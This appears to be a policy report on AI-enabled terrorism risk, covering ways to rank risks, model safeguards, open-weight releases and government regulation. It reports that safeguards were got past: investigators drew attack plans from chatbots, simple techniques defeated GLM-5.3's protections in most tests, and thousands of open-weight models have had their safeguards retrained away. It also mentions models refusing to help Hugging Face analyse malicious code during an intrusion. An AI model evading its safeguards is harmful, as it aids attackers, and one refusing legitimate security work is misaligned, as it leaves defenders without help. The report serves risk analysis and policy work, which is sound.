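Adding up separate risks assumes that each happens alone. Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 50, but 120,000 would die if both happened together. Neither event alone would cause the extra 19,950 deaths. The cyberattack looks minor if analysts assign those deaths to the epidemic, but it looks like one of the worst dangers a country faces if they assign them to the cyberattack. This problem arises in practice because doctors need working computers most when their hospitals are full.

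The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI makes such combinations more important because the same models are now used in biology, hacking and military planning. Damage can also reach further than the attacker planned. In 2017, the malicious program NotPetya spread automatically from its original target to companies around the world.

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that studying each risk separately can make the estimated total harm too low or too high. If two dangers make each other worse, adding their separate totals gives too low a figure. If both grow because AI capability is spreading to more groups, an analyst may count the effect of that spread twice. Kempkey and colleagues do not try to work out which error is larger. They list causes that several dangers share, such as unreliable information and shorter decision times, and suggest that governments examine those causes first.

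### Expected harm, worst case or tractability

Ranking by expected harm counts every death equally, whether from a stabbing or an epidemic, and uses all the available information, including how unlikely some disasters are. It is a sensible default for a government that will spend money on many risks over many years. Its weakness is that one uncertain number can determine the whole ranking. If an analyst includes a one-in-a-million annual chance of a billion deaths, a figure nobody can check, the total rises by 1,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the 40 from conventional attacks.

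Ranking risks by their worst case avoids relying on such probabilities. It also accounts for the fact that 100,000 deaths at once do more damage than the same number spread over centuries. At 40 deaths a year, conventional attacks would take 2,500 years to kill as many people, and hospitals would keep working throughout. In a sudden epidemic, patients with other illnesses would also die for lack of hospital beds, and some losses might be permanent. But someone can always imagine a worse disaster, so a pure worst-case ranking depends on how extreme the imagined scenarios are. Britain limits this problem by considering only *reasonable* worst cases, but officials must still judge probability to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to include.

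The third approach is to rank risks by tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce them. Suppose that £10 million would prevent either a quarter of the 40 added deaths from conventional attacks or a twentieth of the 90 from biological ones. Spending it on conventional attacks would save ten lives a year, compared with 4.5 for biological attacks, so the money should go to the smaller risk. If the same sum could prevent a fifth of the biological deaths, it would save 18 lives a year and should go to biological attacks instead.

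Governments have long reduced dangers they could not remove. During the Cold War, hotlines between leaders made an accidental nuclear war less likely, and later treaties limited the number of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from this that policymakers should look for the part of a risk that is easiest to change. They seem to have a fair number of options for AI. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 measures, and the specialists considered many of the measures both effective and technically feasible. But a measure's tractability also depends on its cost and on whether anyone will carry it out.

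Ranking risks by tractability tends to favour work with visible results. Police can count the plots they stop, but an agency that prevents a once-in-a-thousand-years epidemic has no visible result to report. Measures that help with several dangers partly avoid this problem, and choosing them requires less agreement about which danger is largest. The British government already plans for the consequences that many emergencies share. Spare hospital capacity, for example, is useful after a bombing, an epidemic or a long power cut.

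## Can limits on AI models contain the danger?

Governments can look for the point at which each AI danger is easiest to stop, even if they can't agree which danger is largest. Some measures limit the model or who can use it, while others limit what attackers can do regardless of what a chatbot has told them. Limits on models work best against unskilled people who use closed models, which run on the developer's computers. They work much less well once a similar open-weight model is available, and they do little to prevent attacks that need no special knowledge.

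### Four limits on a model

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests, so the safeguard becomes part of the model's parameters. Monitoring uses separate software that scans requests and answers, blocks some of them and alerts staff, who can close the account. With vetted access, a developer offers the riskiest capabilities only to people who have shown who they are and why they need that access, such as a hospital's security team. Developers also test models before release to find out how strict the other safeguards need to be.

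Many leading developers have written policies that link tests to safeguards, a practice that spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments. If a model's abilities cross a set threshold, the company adds certain protections or holds the model back. Nearly all the policies have thresholds for CBRN weapons and hacking. It is unclear whether companies would keep these promises under commercial pressure.

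Suppose three layered safeguards (refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers) each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. Real safeguards share weaknesses, so more would get through. GAO's investigators obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots despite their protections. Tech Against Terrorism found that three in five models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

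### Precautions against biological and chemical weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes software that checks conversations as they happen, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and tighter security around the model's parameters, because thieves could run a stolen model without any monitoring.

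OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The Active Site trial of mid-2025 models later gave fairly reassuring results, but they left enough doubt to justify the precautions. A developer can also loosen a closed model's filters at any time, so excessive caution is fairly easy to correct.

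But the tests may soon stop being useful for this decision. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic warned it might become "difficult or impossible" to rule out the next level of danger with current methods. If no advanced model can pass, companies will have to apply the strictest safeguards to all of them or accept a risk they can't measure.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

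Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that necessarily comes with a downloaded open-weight model. In the earlier example, losing both filters raises the share of dangerous requests that succeed from one in 1,000 to one in ten. If the user also retrains the model to stop refusing, almost all of these requests succeed.

People often deliberately remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on making safeguards harder to remove, put the number of models altered this way at about 7,000 in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He has said that current defences fail after very little retraining.

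OpenAI tested for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Zhang reports that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology problems relevant to weapons. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add biological risk. But other companies' open-weight models performed about as well, which suggested the added risk was small.

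Judging each release only by its marginal risk can hide a large total increase. If ten releases in a row each raise the danger by 5%, together they raise it by 63%.

The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

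In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past these protections between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing. But even excellent screening would protect only Z.ai's own service, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

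### Whether the delay is long enough

Open-weight models are now roughly five to seven months behind the best released closed models at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a closed model from June suggests a gap of about five months.

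How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost matching the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 longer attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading closed models.

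These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and that the gap is probably widening. The writer, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development instead of banning open weights. A larger lead could help defenders if companies used their internal models to find software flaws and somebody then fixed them.

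Anthropic tried to use the delay by first giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, with similar abilities, arrived about five months later. But repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

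A hypothetical example shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose defenders learn of 10,000 flaws six months before attackers do. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, 2,500 will be left when attackers learn of them. If they take a year to fix half, about 7,100 will be left.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, at first thought the alarm over GLM-5.3 was excessive. On 6 October he pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release, Blanco reports. Later that month companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view but thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working".

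Neither observation is conclusive. A month is a short time to go without a known attack, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. A surge in disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do.

The delay helps less in biology because governments may need years to pass laws on DNA orders or expand vaccine production, whereas a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Governments would have to begin well before any model gave novices substantial help. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). The laboratory trials don't support such a rapid increase in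 the threat, since many users would still lack practical skill, but the trials tested much older models.

Russell suggests building computer chips with a security lock that users cannot remove. Such a lock could limit models that are already public, which few other proposals can do. But manufacturers everywhere would have to cooperate, chips already in use would have no lock, and someone would have to decide which programs to block.

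### How a first major attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and others, including Juelich, wrote it as a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to find the likely causes. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove false.

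Evidence from elsewhere suggests what such mistakes might look like:

- A developer could release a closed model with weak monitoring, or publish the weights of a model that is too dangerous to release.
- A distributor, such as a website that hosts models, could offer copies with the safeguards removed.
- A government could fail to decide in advance when it would intervene. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise limits on open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for imposing them.

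Distributors may be the easiest of the three to overlook. If the main hosting sites removed altered models, copies would survive elsewhere, but casual users would have more trouble finding them.

In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper says the study defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. Casper thinks a very large attack of this kind will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

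That prediction is plausible but rules out very little. Every model is either open or closed, so the prediction would fail mainly if an attack used a closed model with good safeguards. After such an attack, people would probably conclude that the safeguards had been poor. A fairer test would need independent experts to rate each model's safeguards beforehand.

People may also disagree about whether an attack was "AI-enabled". Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in single attacks, and former members say the group uses AI in planning, but nobody knows how many deaths AI has added. The nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they would not show whether Brobst is right that conventional attacks are the more likely danger.

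### Controls outside the model

An attacker needs more than an answer from a chatbot. The table compares the main ways to stop the rest of an attack.

| Risk | Main control outside the model | Main weakness | Where protection is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders | Some suppliers may not screen | Both are needed |
| Chemical weapons | Control of ingredients | Many have ordinary uses | Outside the model |
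| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Guarding and tracking of materials | Secret state programmes | Outside the model |
| Conventional attacks | Policing and intelligence | Lone attackers give few warnings | Outside the model |
| Cyberattacks | Software repair and backups | Slow repairs at small organisations | Outside, with model limits to buy time |
| Harm to social cohesion | Fast, trustworthy public information | People may distrust the source | Outside the model |

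Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the attacker used an open-weight model or a textbook. But it is voluntary in many places. An American framework from 2024 applied to buyers with federal research money but not to other private customers. Some laboratories can also make DNA with their own machines, and screening can't stop people from collecting an organism that exists in nature.

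Limits on AI models add the most protection against biological attacks, because lack of skill is a large part of what holds attackers back. Model safeguards and DNA screening also fail in different ways, so one may stop an attacker who gets past the other.

Controlling precursors, the ingredients for a weapon, is better suited to chemical attacks, because suppliers may notice the large orders that a mass killing would require. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections, and the European Union restricts public sales of some ingredients for explosives. But in July 2023 the US Congress let the country's main programme for protecting dangerous chemicals at industrial sites expire.

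Knives and vehicles are too common to control, so police and intelligence services have to find the attacker instead. They can look for threats, suspicious purchases and contact with known extremists. A chatbot company may also hold evidence of a plot, but not if the attacker used a downloaded model. Established groups such as Boko Haram are mainly a military and political problem. Better refusals by AI models would inconvenience these groups' AI units but would not take away their weapons, money or territory.

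Fixing software flaws helps prevent cyberattacks whether or not the attacker uses AI, and backups limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Restricting the strongest models still helps, mainly by giving defenders time to fix those flaws.

Limits on AI models help least with risks to social cohesion, because propagandists don't need a frontier model to write false stories, and finding an audience is harder than writing. Governments can help by publishing accurate information quickly. After the Southport stabbings in 2024, a false name for the attacker spread within hours, and rioting began two days before a judge allowed the press to report his real name. An earlier statement might not have persuaded everyone, but it would have given the rumour less time to spread unchallenged.

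Qiao and colleagues recommend a similar division of effort. Governments should quickly contain frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they should require tests before deployment, set danger thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. An open-weight release makes shutdown impossible, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before release.

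### What the limits cost

Restrictions also affect people with legitimate uses for the models. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse malicious code during an intrusion. Giving vetted users more access may not solve this for everyone. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a small water company or volunteer programmer may struggle to show that they qualify.

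Independent researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works and where it fails. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that start-ups, teachers and governments get tools that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Amodei favours more caution, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American companies to release more open models. Both have a commercial interest, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run either kind.

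In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject a simple choice between open and closed models. A developer could, for instance, give researchers early access, wait for the results of dangerous-capability tests, and publish the weights only if the added risk is small. This would keep many of the benefits of open release, though users would lose some of them with each delay.

Monitoring creates a privacy problem because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics. Software that looks for plots has to scan innocent conversations too, and identity checks can link those conversations to a name. In Breaking Defense (2026), Brobst warned that a major attack could lead the American government to require data collection and surveillance. Privacy would suffer less if companies scanned only for a few severe dangers, deleted harmless records quickly and told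 the police only about credible threats. People who run open-weight models at home avoid this monitoring, which helps dissidents as well as terrorists.

### American law and policy

The US government relied heavily on voluntary measures until mid-2026. In November 2025 Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, predicted that companies would share less information as the drawbacks of openness grew. They wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, to lead on AI risk, and officials to prepare compulsory testing in case the voluntary system failed. They opposed burdensome rules but thought a disaster could hurt the industry more than such rules would, as the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents had hurt nuclear power.

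In March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) objected that this would remove some of the few protections against catastrophe. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks.

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Thirty days is long enough for many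 computer tests but too short to repeat a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

Members of Congress have proposed three broader laws, none of which had passed by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the main differences:

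| Proposal | Main feature | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval comes before release, so errors are hard to correct for open weights |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some unintended harm | Still a draft, with most measures starting after 18 months |

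The MONITOR Act would give the US government the clearest chance to stop the release of a dangerous American model. The SAFE AI Act would give officials a closer look at models before release and could let them limit how fast capabilities grow. But neither would give the government much control over model weights published in China, which people can download from almost anywhere.

A narrower bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI to threaten the United States. The House passed it in November 2025, but the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. The assessments would not stop an attack, but they could supply some of the missing evidence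 on conventional terrorism, especially if officials recorded what AI added to each plot.

### The European Union and China

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models that reach the level of "systemic risk". A voluntary code from July 2025 helps companies comply and lists four risks for them to examine: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like most of the official reviews, the code has no separate category for conventional terrorism.

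China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, with particular attention to political content. Its non-binding AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, also covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Z.ai's delay suggests that some Chinese developers now consider such risks before releasing weights, but the delay was the company's own decision.

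Peter Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss the subject. An agreement between the two countries to test open-weight models before release would cover many of the strongest developers, though it would need support from other countries. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.
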